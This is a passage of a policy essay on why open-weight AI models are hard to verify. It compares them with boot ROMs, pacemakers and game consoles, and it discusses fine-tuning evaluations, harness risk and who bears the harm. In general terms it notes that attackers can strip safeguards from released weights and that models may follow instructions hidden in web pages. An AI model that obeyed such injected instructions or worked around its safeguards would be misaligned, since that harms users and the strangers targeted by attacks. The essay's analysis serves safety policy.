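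A model that finds flaws in software is doing what its developer trained it to do, whether it helps Mozilla make its browser safer or helps a burglar attempt a break-in. Turning a flaw into a working attack is also useful to a defender, who may need to prove that the flaw is real before a busy company will fix it. Whether the ability causes harm depends on the user's purpose, which may not appear anywhere in the request.

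Among the devices, the old Medtronic pumps come closest to this, because some patients valued the open radio link that officials regarded as a flaw. But a private key for each owner could have kept the link useful to patients while shutting out strangers. A developer cannot lock an ability in released weights this way, because anyone who has the weights could remove the lock. The developer has to leave the ability out for everyone or accept that attackers will have it too.

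This makes it unclear what someone verifying a model before release should check. They could compare its behaviour with the developer's written rules, as Scale AI did for Inkling, which is the nearest equivalent to checking a boot ROM against its specification. A proof about a boot ROM can cover everything an attacker might send over a cable, because the attacker cannot rewrite the code. But attackers can modify a model once its weights are published, so the comparison applies only to the model as released, and no rule about its behaviour is guaranteed to hold after they change it.

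A worst-case fine-tuning test is more informative, but it produces a score, and somebody has to decide what score is too high. A boot ROM that writes outside its memory is always defective, but the importance of a 54 per cent score on a test of building attacks depends on what other models can do, how well people have protected the likely targets, and how much the tools around the model will improve.

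A verifier has to check more than the weights. In Hall, *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety*, the Cambridge researcher Hanna Foerster says that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software around the model. Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face adds that safety increasingly depends on the whole system, including its permissions. A company building a product can check its own system, but the developer of an open-weight model has to guess what systems strangers will build.

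Buytaert once wanted an agency to approve software as the FDA approves drugs. He changed his mind because the FDA approves a drug for particular uses, and a general-purpose model has too many uses for that approach. He now prefers a comparison with cars, where makers must meet safety standards, drivers need licences and, in many states, a bar can be liable for serving someone who is visibly drunk. This comparison works better for products built on models, because their makers and users can usually be found. It works less well when a model's user is anonymous, lives abroad and has removed its safeguards.

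Models also have ordinary defects, such as giving wrong answers, leaking private data or following instructions hidden in a web page. In these cases a verifier can say what the model should have done, and the people running it usually want the defect fixed. Chip makers' experience applies most directly to such defects, although they are not the main reason people worry about open weights.

### Who is harmed

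Whether a fix spreads depends largely on whether the person who has the flawed product is also the person it endangers.

| Product | Who has it | Who is mainly at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pacemaker or insulin pump | The patient | The patient |
| iPhone | The owner | The owner, if someone else gets the phone |
| Switch or Xbox One | The owner | The console maker and companies that sell games |
| Open-weight model with an ordinary defect | A business or other user | The user and their customers |
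| Open-weight model used in an attack | The attacker | Strangers |

Most of Abbott's heart implants did not get the update, even though patients had a strong interest in a safe device. Uptake should be far lower when owners want the flaw, as many Switch owners did. In this respect, the consoles are the best comparison for the misuse of open weights, although the possible harm is closer to that from flawed medical devices.

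Even the console cases make chips and weights look more alike than they are. Nintendo could at least ban pirates from its online services, but the victim of an attack that uses an open-weight model normally has no similar leverage over the attacker. The developer has none either, unless the attacker also uses its hosted service.

The maker's commercial interests also differ. Piracy would have cost Microsoft money, and Intel's angry customers could buy from someone else. If a model helps a criminal attack strangers, the victims were probably never the developer's customers, and the criminal has no reason to complain. The developer may be embarrassed, but unless the law makes it pay for the harm, it has weaker commercial reasons to test thoroughly than a games console maker does.
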